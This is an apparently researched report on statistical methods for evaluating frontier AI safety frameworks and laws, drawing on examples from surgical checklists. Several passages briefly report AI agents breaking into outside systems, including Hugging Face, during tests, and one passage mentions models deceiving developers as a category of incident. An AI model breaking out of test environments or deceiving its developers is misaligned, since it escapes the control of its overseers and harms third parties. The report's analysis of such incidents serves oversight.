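A weighted average of three quarters P and one quarter Q, with no weight on R, matches the adopter's first three years exactly. In year 4 the weighted average has 16.5 incidents and the adopter has 12, so the estimated effect is −4.5 incidents.

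To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researcher runs placebo tests, treating each donor in turn as the adopter, building a synthetic version of it from other firms, and calculating its gap. Some donors, like R, are hard to reproduce and would show a large gap anyway, so researchers usually divide each gap by the error of the fit before adoption. The p-value is the share of all firms, including the real adopter, whose result is at least as extreme as the adopter's. With J donors, it can't be lower than 1/(J + 1), which is 1/4 here.

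The best-known application of the synthetic control method, a study of California's 1988 tobacco programme by Alberto Abadie and colleagues, had 38 other states for comparison. California's result was the most extreme of the 39, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. When Anthropic adopted its safety framework in September 2023, the other fifteen companies on METR's list or the Future of Life Institute's had none, which would allow a p-value as low as 1/16, or 0.06. But OpenAI adopted its own framework three months later, so it could no longer serve as a comparison, and some of the fifteen, such as xAI, had not yet released a model when Anthropic acted. Only four of the fifteen still had no framework in June 2026, which raises the minimum p-value to 1/5.

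A weighted average also can't lie outside the range of its donors' values. If the leading developer has 40 incidents a year and no donor has more than 15, no weighted average of the donors will reach 40. This is a problem because the firms whose practices matter most are at the edge of the range.

### How well developers fit the assumptions

Firms choose when to adopt, often in response to trouble. Suppose a developer that averages five incidents a year has nine in a bad year, publishes a framework and then returns to five, as it would have done anyway. If incidents at other firms stay flat, a difference-in-differences estimate would attribute the drop of four to the framework. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter found a similar pattern in American job-training programmes, where trainees' earnings had dipped just before they enrolled. Researchers could correct for this with several years of earlier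 records, which would show that nine was unusual, and internal documents, which might show why the firm acted when it did. The Seoul deadline also helps a little, since diplomats set the date, presumably with little influence from individual firms' incidents. But companies still decided whether to sign and what to publish. In December 2025 METR counted frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories, although IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

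Rising capability is a bigger problem, because it changes the underlying risk faster at some firms than at others. Suppose a leading developer adopts a framework and its incidents rise from 10 to 14, but they would have risen to 18 without the framework because its models became much more capable. Incidents at a firm with weaker models and no framework rise from 10 to 12. The estimate is (14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = +2, so the framework appears to have caused two incidents even though it prevented four.

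Callaway and Sant'Anna's method allows for this if the researcher can compare adopters with untreated firms of similar capability. Companies could supply the necessary data, such as how many agents they run and how their models score on the same tests over time. But the data would help only if such untreated firms existed, and there have been almost none at the frontier since early 2025.

Another option is to run today's tests on models released between September 2023 and February 2025, when only some leading developers had adopted a framework. Anyone can still test Meta's Llama models from that time because Meta published the weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to provide access to their old models. The tests would measure only model behaviour and miss a framework's effects on people and procedures, but the outcome measure would at least be the same for every firm and date.

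Interference between firms is the failure that more data can do least about. If one firm's adoption changes what the control firm does, then

estimate = effect on the adopter − effect of the adoption on the control firm.

Suppose a framework prevents three incidents at the firm that adopts it. If a rival copies some of the precautions and has one fewer incident, the estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2, which is too small. If the rival instead has two more incidents because it rushes out a model while the adopter is being careful, the estimate is −3 − 2 = −5. The framework looks more effective in the second case, even though it reduced the industry's total by only one incident, compared with four in the first.

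Some frameworks now build this dependence into their rules. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards to account for the risk that other developers' releases already create. According to the Future of Life Institute, it can do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the others'. A rival's release can therefore change OpenAI's treatment without any change in OpenAI's policy. Researchers could use a record of who copied whom, and when, to identify contaminated comparisons, but they would still need a frontier developer that ignores its competitors to compare against.

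The content of frameworks also changes after adoption. METR's two 2025 editions list which companies' frameworks contained each of nine elements, and the lists differ for five of the nine. For example, the December edition credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, but the March edition does not. The risks covered also changed. OpenAI's framework covered persuasion in March but not in December, and by December Google DeepMind's had added a category for harmful manipulation. A researcher studying manipulation by AI models would have to code OpenAI as dropping coverage of it in the same year that Google DeepMind added it, although a variable for "has a framework" would be "yes" for both throughout.

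This problem is the easiest to repair, because METR archives the old versions and a researcher can code each clause with its date. But each clause then has fewer adopters, which reduces statistical power even further.

Finally, few untreated firms remain. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework by June 2026. Even these firms are partly treated, because the three Chinese companies have signed commitments from a Chinese government research institute and Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments. One of the Institute's reviewers called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference", so the difference from having no policy may be small. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer it covers to publish a framework. Researchers can't replace the lost untreated frontier firms with future data, so records from before 2025 are more valuable than any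 new data they could collect.

### When firms weaken a commitment

Even after every firm has adopted a practice, there is still variation to study if a firm later drops it. If the practice reduces harm, outcomes should get worse after the firm drops it. A confounder that explains an improvement at adoption, such as growing experience with safety work, will not usually explain this decline.

The most important reversal so far concerns pledges to pause. Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that the company rolled back a commitment to pause unilaterally and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. They also report weaker commitments at three other firms.

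| Company | Framework in force in June 2026 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | version 3.2, April 2026 | a pause now depends on competitors, since version 3.0 |
| OpenAI | version 2, April 2025 | requirements can depend on competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | version 3.1, April 2026 | earlier pause commitments "effectively voided" |
| Meta | version 2, April 2026 | weaker pause commitments |

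The evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from safety pledges is weaker than Axios' headline suggests. The Institute includes all four firms in its key findings, but its detailed discussion attributes the claims about these three to one of the seven reviewers. In its December 2025 comparison, METR still listed version 2 of OpenAI's framework as having conditions for halting development, as it had listed version 1 in the March edition. METR and the reviewer may both be right, because METR recorded whether a framework contains such conditions and the reviewer judged how firm they are. A researcher who relied on METR's yes-or-no coding would find no reversal at OpenAI.

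The methods need some adjustment because Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that a unit stays treated once it has adopted a policy, and a reversal violates that assumption. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) covers policies that can move in either direction, and stresses that controls should have started from the same position. For Anthropic in February 2026, the controls would be firms that also had a pause commitment and kept it. In December 2025, METR listed eight companies with conditions for halting development: the four in the table, plus Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A researcher would first have to check that none of these last four had weakened its conditions as well. With four firms against four, the smallest one-sided p-value would be 1/70, but the two groups differ greatly in how powerful their models are.

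The four reversals are unlikely to be independent either. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It cannot have caused OpenAI's change, which came ten months earlier. It could have caused the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta, whose current versions appeared within two months of Anthropic's, although all four firms could also have been reacting to the same competition. If the firms were following one another, the four reversals are closer to one event than to four.

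Anthropic also changed several things at once. Its current framework includes a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, which the Institute describes as an improvement, and a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic's record got better or worse after February, a researcher couldn't separate the effect of losing the pledge from the effect of the new reviews. The period before February isn't a clean baseline either, because Zhu's comparison of versions showed that Anthropic had already softened one pause commitment in an earlier revision.

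Selection bias is most severe here because a company has the strongest reason to drop a pledge when it expects the pledge to constrain it soon. If the company drops the pledge in time, all the difficult decisions fall in the years without it, and the pledge is never tested.

### What outcome could register the change

Incident counts are a poor outcome measure. Of the four break-ins during tests that Anthropic has disclosed, one dates from January 2026, before the new framework, and the other three from April or later. The break-ins happened because test networks were connected to the internet, and a promise to pause development has no obvious bearing on that, so the threefold increase after Anthropic dropped its pledge is weak evidence that the change in policy mattered. Anthropic's models were also changing quickly (in April it described Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown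 software flaws), so incidents might have risen under either policy.

Pauses themselves are closer to what the pledge was about, but they are rare, because a pledge matters only when a model reaches a danger threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. Suppose that happens once in every five firm-years, and that a firm then pauses 80 percent of the time with a pledge and 30 percent without one. The chance of a pause in a given firm-year is

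0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent with the pledge, and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent without it.

The chance that none of four firms pauses in a given year is 50 percent if they all have the pledge and 78 percent if none does, so a year without pauses is weak evidence either way. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 150 firm-years with the pledge and as many without it, and four firms would need nearly forty years to produce each set.

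Pledges that depend on competitors are also hard to evaluate by comparing firms. The Institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes, and notes in its full report that recent calls for a pause from leading developers all require others to stop at the same time. If every firm will pause only when the others do, each can keep its word whether all of them pause or none do. A comparison between firms shows no difference in either case, even though the outcomes for the world are very different. Only a comparison of the whole industry at different times could detect the effect, with a sample of one industry.

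A better outcome to measure would be a company's decision each time a model reaches a threshold. An outside assessor could record which safeguards the framework required, which were in place, and whether the company paused, delayed or went ahead. With the probabilities above, about 15 occasions with the pledge and 15 without it would be enough to detect its effect on pausing, assuming the occasions were independent and otherwise alike. At one occasion per five firm-years, each group would still need 75 firm-years of data, but models may reach thresholds more often as they improve.

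The companies' own rules should generate some of the necessary records. OpenAI must announce when it adjusts its safeguards because of a competitor. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must both explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in it. Counting these decisions would show how often a firm used its new freedom, and so how often the old pledge might have made a difference. By contrast, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 would count as a case where a firm held back even though its framework was, according to the reviewer, already weaker.

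## Legal thresholds and start dates

Almost all frontier firms have voluntarily adopted the practices researchers want to study, so there are few untreated firms to compare them with. Laws could provide new comparisons, because a legislature decides which developers must follow a practice and when they must start. Several AI laws apply only above a fixed amount of computing power or revenue, so a researcher can compare models or companies just above the threshold with those just below it. A researcher can also compare the same companies before and after a law takes effect.

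### Comparing models on either side of a line

Regression discontinuity requires a scored variable and a cutoff above which a rule applies. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the design in 1960 by comparing American students whose exam scores were barely high enough to earn a public certificate with students who had narrowly missed one. Students one point above the cutoff are much like those one point below it, so whether a student near the cutoff gets the certificate is largely luck.

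For AI models, the scored variable is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose a law requires outside testing for every model above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that larger models have more incidents and that testing prevents three incidents per model.

| Training compute (×10²⁶) | Tested? | Incidents without testing | Observed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
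| 0.7 | no | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | no | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | yes | 11 | 8 |
| 1.3 | yes | 13 | 10 |

The tested models average nine incidents and the untested ones eight, so a plain comparison suggests that testing adds one. The two models nearest the cutoff give 8 − 9 = −1, which has the right sign but is too small, because even these two differ in size. The researcher therefore fits a straight line to the models on each side and extends both lines to the cutoff. They reach ten incidents from below and seven from above, and the difference is the true effect, −3. In general,

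effect at the cutoff = average outcome approached from above − average outcome approached from below.

Comparing outcomes just above and just below a legal compute threshold can reveal the law's effect if outcomes would have changed smoothly through the threshold without the law. Statisticians call this the continuity assumption. Incidents can rise steeply with compute, as long as they wouldn't have jumped at exactly 10²⁶ operations without the law. The assumption is plausible because 10²⁶ is a round number with no technical significance. It fails if another rule begins at the same threshold, or if developers choose which side of it to be on.

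If developers avoid the law by keeping models just under the threshold, models will bunch there. Justin McCrary's 2008 test for this kind of bunching checks whether the density of observations jumps at the threshold. A simpler version looks only at models in a narrow band around the threshold and assumes that, without avoidance, each is equally likely to fall on either side. Even if every model in the band falls below the threshold, the result is significant at the 5 percent level only with six or more models. If 70 percent of models in the band were below the threshold, detecting the bunching with 80 percent power would take about 47 models, so failing to find it among a dozen is weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the law.

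Bunching would itself be a finding, because it would show that developers consider the law a burden. But it would also make estimates of the law's effect on incidents unreliable, because developers who act to avoid a safety rule probably differ from other developers.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to units near the cutoff. In the example, testing prevents three incidents for a model trained with about 10²⁶ operations. For a model a hundred times larger, it might prevent thirty or none, and no untested model of that size exists for comparison.

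### The lines in the statutes

The EU and three American states have laws with usable cutoffs.

| Law | Cutoff | Main duties above it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
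| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | the same two cutoffs | similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | the same two cutoffs | similar, with annual independent audits of large developers | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

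The Californian law, reproduced in full in the AGORA policy archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its thresholds. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind's total includes all of Alphabet's revenue. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definitions.

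According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's original act defined a large developer by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. If a developer had planned its training around the old definition, its compute would now appear near a threshold that no law uses.

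Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

Congress may also limit what the states can require. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of December 2, the country still had no comprehensive federal law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead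 on AI Regulation* (2026). The state thresholds may change too, since California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### Problems at the cutoff

The $500 million revenue threshold is the easier one to rule out as a natural experiment. It separates companies rather than models, and it matters only for companies above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alphabet and Meta earn hundreds of times that amount of revenue. A permutation test needs at least three developers on each side to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and there are probably not six developers of such large models with revenue near $500 million. Even if there were, the result would describe companies of that size and not OpenAI.

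The compute thresholds offer more units, but compute is poorly measured because developers often don't publish it and outsiders have to estimate it. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, a model whose estimate is 10 percent below the threshold has about a 44 percent chance of really being above it, and one whose estimate is 10 percent above has about a 55 percent chance. The share of models that the law covers then rises gradually with estimated compute instead of jumping from 0 to 100 percent at the threshold, so there is no discontinuity to study.

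Developers' own records would solve only part of this problem, because the total depends on what one counts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, argued in an article with writers from Google DeepMind that legal measures of compute omit methods that now matter a lot. One is generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. At the same ratio, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be below the threshold if synthetic data didn't count and above it, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, if it did. The EU counts synthetic data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it.

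Developers also choose how much compute to use, and they plan large training runs in advance. California's review of its definitions is supposed to favour rules that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. This is fair to the companies, but it also makes it easier for them to stay just below the threshold. The review must also favour definitions that outsiders can verify, which would help researchers.

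A developer can stay below a compute threshold without giving up much capability through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. According to Epoch AI, most rules count only the smaller model's training run. If developers use distillation mainly to avoid the law, models just below the threshold will be more capable than their compute suggests. The continuity assumption then fails even if no bunching is visible in the data.

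A company that trains one model above 10²⁶ operations needs procedures to meet its legal duties for that model, and the same staff will probably use them on the company's smaller models. Comparing OpenAI's models above and below the threshold would therefore understate the effect of the law. It would be better to compare the models above the threshold with small models from companies that have never crossed it, but those companies differ from OpenAI in other ways.

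Several duties also start at each threshold. A Californian developer that crosses the revenue threshold has to publish a framework covering ten topics, summarise its risk assessments, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A jump in outcomes at the threshold would reflect the joint effect of all these duties, so it couldn't show whether the risk assessments mattered more than the public disclosure.

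Suppose a researcher nevertheless wants to isolate outside testing. Some developers below the line already use outside testers, and some above it may not, so the law changes only the share that do. Economists call this a fuzzy design and calculate

effect of testing = jump in incidents / jump in the share of models with testing.

If the share of models tested rises from 60 to 80 percent at the legal threshold and incidents fall by 0.6 per model, testing appears to prevent 0.6/0.2 = 3 incidents per tested model. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the chance error by five, so the study needs 25 times as many models to be as precise as one in which the share rises from 0 to 100 percent. The estimate also wrongly attributes to testing the effects of the other duties that begin at the same threshold.

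The EU cutoff is also fuzzy because the AI Act only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the cutoff. These exceptions are not random, because they depend on how dangerous the model seems.

Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028 and uses the same revenue threshold as duties that already apply in California. Comparing developers just above and just below the threshold in 2028 would therefore measure the combined effect of all these duties. A researcher could subtract the 2027 difference between the two groups from the 2028 difference, which would leave mainly the effect of the audits. Illinois's framework requirement also starts in 2028, but it adds little for companies that already publish a framework under California's law. This method would work only if there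 were enough developers near the threshold to measure the difference in each year.

### Whether more models will make the design feasible

The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolates the growth of computing power and how developers divide it among models of different sizes. Its median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ operations, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148.

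Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is similar, at 24. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models and date from spring 2025.

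Most of these models will be of no use for a discontinuity design, which needs models that are close to the threshold and appear after the law takes effect. Of the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above the EU threshold, about half will exceed it by more than a factor of ten. Their year-by-year forecasts allow a rough count of the usable models for the 10²⁶ threshold, assuming that models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale within each factor of ten.

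| Forecast for 2026 to 2028 | New models from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | New models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Within a factor of two of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 33 | 19 |
| Median | 46 | 47 | 28 |
| High | 105 | 81 | 56 |

A factor of two either way is already a wide band, running from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The researcher would have to fit a sloping line on each side, which takes about four times as many models as comparing averages. If n models are evenly spread across one side of the band, the variance of their average is σ²/n, but the variance of the fitted line at its end is 4σ²/n. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes about 34 independent models with a comparison of averages and about 130 with fitted lines. Even the high forecast gives fewer than half that many models.

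The real supply could be larger because Epoch AI's database leaves out many models well behind the frontier. At 10²³ operations, for example, it contained 156 notable models when at least 324 existed. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the company built the second from the first. Counting them separately would add observations, but closely related ones. But Kumar and Manning point out that some models in their forecast will be available only in countries such as China, where neither the EU's rules nor the American ones apply.

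The threshold of 10²⁶ operations marked the largest models in the world in February 2025, when xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's database to exceed it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2028. Models near the 10²⁶ threshold would then have about a hundredth of the compute of the largest ones, so a study of them wouldn't show how the law affects leading developers. It would still help California with its annual review, because the state needs to know what the duties achieve for models near the threshold when it decides whether to raise or lower it slightly.

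The design could work sooner for outcomes that the law strongly affects. Suppose 14 models lie just below the line and 14 just above, and developers publish model reports for all 14 above it but only six below. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002, if the models are independent. This would be good evidence that the law increased disclosure, but it would not show whether the law reduced harm.

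A threshold could also move with the frontier, which would keep it close to the leading developers. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year above that line through 2028. But only about 15 new models a year would fall within half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) on either side of the line, so collecting 130 would take nearly nine years.

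### Before and after a start date

An interrupted time series uses a date as the cutoff. The researcher records an outcome at regular intervals, fits the trend before the law began, and projects it forward. The projection stands in for the counterfactual. With T as the start date, the usual model is

outcome at time t = a + b × t + c × (1 if t ≥ T, otherwise 0) + d × (t − T, if t ≥ T, otherwise 0) + chance error,

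where a and b describe the earlier trend, c is the immediate change in level and d is the change in slope.

Suppose developers had 4, 6, 8 and 10 incidents in the four quarters before a law and 9 in the first quarter after it. If incidents would have kept rising by two a quarter, the projection is 12 and the estimated effect is −3. If the researcher assumes steady percentage growth instead, the best-fitting projection is about 14 and the effect is about −5. Four quarters of data are too few to tell which trend is right, and at AI companies both the number of agents and their capabilities have been changing fast.

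Nothing else that affects the outcome may change at the start date. Both of the dates that have passed fail this condition.

| Start date | What happened around the same time |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, January 1, 2026 | December 11: an executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. December 19: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act. January 6: a bill to amend it appears. February: Anthropic replaces its safety framework. |
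| EU enforcement powers, August 2, 2026 | Mid-July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. July 30 to August 5: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclose break-ins during tests. August 7: OpenAI announces restrictions on work with GPT-6 Astra. |

The December executive order (described in Broadband Breakfast) may have made companies less afraid of California's law just as it took effect. The signing of New York's RAISE Act (dated from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) may have made them expect more regulation. Confounding is worse in August, because the disclosures concern the outcome a researcher would measure. Public incident counts rose around the date the EU gained its powers, mainly because Anthropic searched its old transcripts. If OpenAI tightened security in August, the break-in would also explain it more easily than the European Commission's powers would.

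Developers also had time to act before either date. California's governor signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, and the EU's duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. If companies prepare gradually, the change will be spread over the months before the start date and look like part of the earlier trend. The legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the law may have changed little at those companies in January.

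Official incident counts can't fill the gap, because reporting to the state began with the law, so there are no earlier counts to compare against. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a large catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so many of the 2026 break-ins may not qualify. California's first annual report is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's from January 1, 2028, but both states will publish only anonymous totals. These won't show which company improved, or whether the incidents came from models above a given size.

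Companies outside the law are hard to find for a difference-in-differences comparison, which would use them to remove the effect of events that hit the whole industry equally. The laws apply according to where a model is developed or offered, not where the company is based, and frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere. New York's act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard. A company based in Texas therefore can't serve as an untreated comparison for one based in California.

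Utah's legislature considered a bill, HB 286, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House opposed it. Utah is useless as a control for studying the effect of California's law on frontier models, because people in Utah use the models that developers built under California's rules. In a more usual policy study, such as one on speed limits, a state whose bill narrowly failed would be an excellent control.

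Companies could in principle withdraw from a state with strict rules. At the debate Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that some services might do so. Access to a model would then differ between states, but the developer would still have trained and tested it in one way for everyone else.

A company's models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are a possible control for its larger ones. If reports on the larger models became more detailed after January 2026 while reports on the smaller ones didn't, news that affected the whole company couldn't easily explain the difference. Spillover between large and small models would still bias the result. Comparing the same companies before and after that date at least avoids the problem in Zhu's comparison of framework revisions, where the two periods contained different firms.

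January 2028, when Illinois's audits start, will probably be the best of these dates to study. By then California will have collected incident reports for two years, and the audits will be the main new duty. Researchers would need monthly or quarterly incident counts for each company, which the states could share confidentially, and the number of agents each company runs. They could then measure the change in incidents at January 2028 and at dates when no law began. If they test ten dates, including January 2028, and it shows the largest change, the p-value is 0.1. Auditors, like outside testers, may also raise the count by finding more incidents.

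Audits will start later for companies that first qualify after January 2028. Those companies could serve as controls until their audits start, but they will be growing quickly and will be smaller than the developers already under audit.

### Refusing the EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, seems to provide the untreated group that the laws lack. Companies can voluntarily sign its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security to show that they comply with the AI Act. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

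The Future of Life Institute's scores from July 2026 show what a comparison would look like.

| Position in August 2025 | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Mistral 0.33 | 1.82 |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Had not signed | Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.89 |

Excluding xAI leaves eight companies, four of which are full signatories. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, five give an average at least as high as the full signatories' average, so the one-sided p-value is 0.07. In a study of safety practices, however, xAI arguably belongs with the signatories, because it accepted the only chapter on safety. Counting it as one lowers the signatories' average to 1.59 and raises the p-value to 15/126, or 0.12.

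Neither figure measures the code's effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks at least a year before the code existed, so signing was less of a burden for them than for a company with no such policy. The same self-selection separated early from late signatories of the White House commitments. Restricting the comparison to American companies doesn't remove it. Meta refused to sign the safety chapter and scored 1.32, while xAI signed it and scored 0.65, but few people would conclude from this pair that signing makes a developer less safe.

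The AI Act also applies to companies that refused to sign the code. Meta, for example, has to show in some other way that its models in Europe comply. At best, comparing signatories with companies that refused would measure the effect of following the code instead of another route to compliance.

A refusal to sign for reasons unrelated to safety would be more informative. xAI came close, objecting to the code's copyright rules and its effect on innovation, but it then signed the safety chapter and so can't serve as an untreated comparison on safety. Scoring each company against the chapter's requirements as of June 2025, and again a year later, would show whether signatories had improved more than Meta or had started ahead.

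## What natural experiments on safety practices have shown in other industries

Researchers in surgery, workplace safety and nuclear power have had far more data than frontier AI developers can offer, but they still struggle to measure the effects of safety practices. A surgical checklist that seemed to halve deaths in a study of eight hospitals had no significant effect on deaths in a study of 101 hospitals. Random workplace inspections reduced injuries by 9 percent in one study and by about 3 percent in a much larger one.

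### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Staff go through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity, check that antibiotics have been given in time, and count the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. There was no control group. They couldn't assign the checklist to only some operating rooms in a hospital because they thought staff would carry its habits into the others. They kept the study under a year so that a general improvement in surgery would be unlikely to explain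 the results.

Eight hospitals, about the number of frontier developers, can provide good evidence of a change when each has hundreds of patients. Complications fell at all eight. If each hospital had been equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 2/256, or 0.008. Deaths fell at seven and rose at one, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. But anything else that affected all eight hospitals, such as taking part in a prominent study, could have produced the same pattern.

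Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. From July 2010, Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist, and all 101 hospitals in the study had adopted one by that September. They compared operations in three months before each hospital's adoption with those in three months after it, leaving out the months immediately around the change.

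The third study in the table, from Norway, is a randomised trial.

| Study | Units | Operations or patients, before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5 specialties in 2 hospitals | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% → 1.0% | 19.9% → 12.4% |

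Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant.

### Why the checklist results differ

Limited statistical power probably explains part of the difference in deaths. The percentages that Haynes and colleagues give for each hospital imply only 58 deaths before the checklist and 31 after. If the checklist really reduces deaths by 9 percent, the best estimate from Ontario, a study the size of the first one would detect the effect about 8 percent of the time, and a significant result would overstate it almost fivefold on average. The typical significant result would then be a fall of about 0.65 percentage points, close to the 0.7 that the eight hospitals reported.

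The Ontario study's 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher, which rules out a halving but not a smaller, worthwhile benefit. A true fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Detecting it with 80 percent power would take roughly 295,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as Ontario had. Urbach and colleagues correctly write that inadequate power can't explain why they failed to reproduce the earlier large effects, but their study was too small to detect a 9 percent reduction.

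Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in complications, because the fall in the eight hospitals was about six times its standard error.

Weak implementation is another possibility. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but the province didn't require team training. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, doubts these self-reported figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. Deaths there fell sharply among patients with a completed checklist and rose among those without one. Selection probably explains most of that difference, since a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time to complete the checklist.

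The hospitals also started from different baselines. About 61 percent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with around 10 percent in the earlier study, so the average Ontario patient faced less risk to begin with. This can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent. Existing habits may matter more. One of the eight hospitals raised the share of patients who were given antibiotics properly from 30 to 96 percent, and its complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. A hospital that already gave antibiotics on time couldn't have gained as much. In the four high-income hospitals, which are the most like Ontario's, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which wasn't a significant change either.

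The hospital that started at 21.4 percent may also have had an unusually bad few months and then recovered anyway, like the developer that adopts a framework after a bad year, an effect called regression to the mean. Haynes and colleagues chose their hospitals for geographic spread, not for poor records, so this bias should be limited. Without that hospital, the overall complication rate would still have fallen from 10.0 to 7.0 percent.

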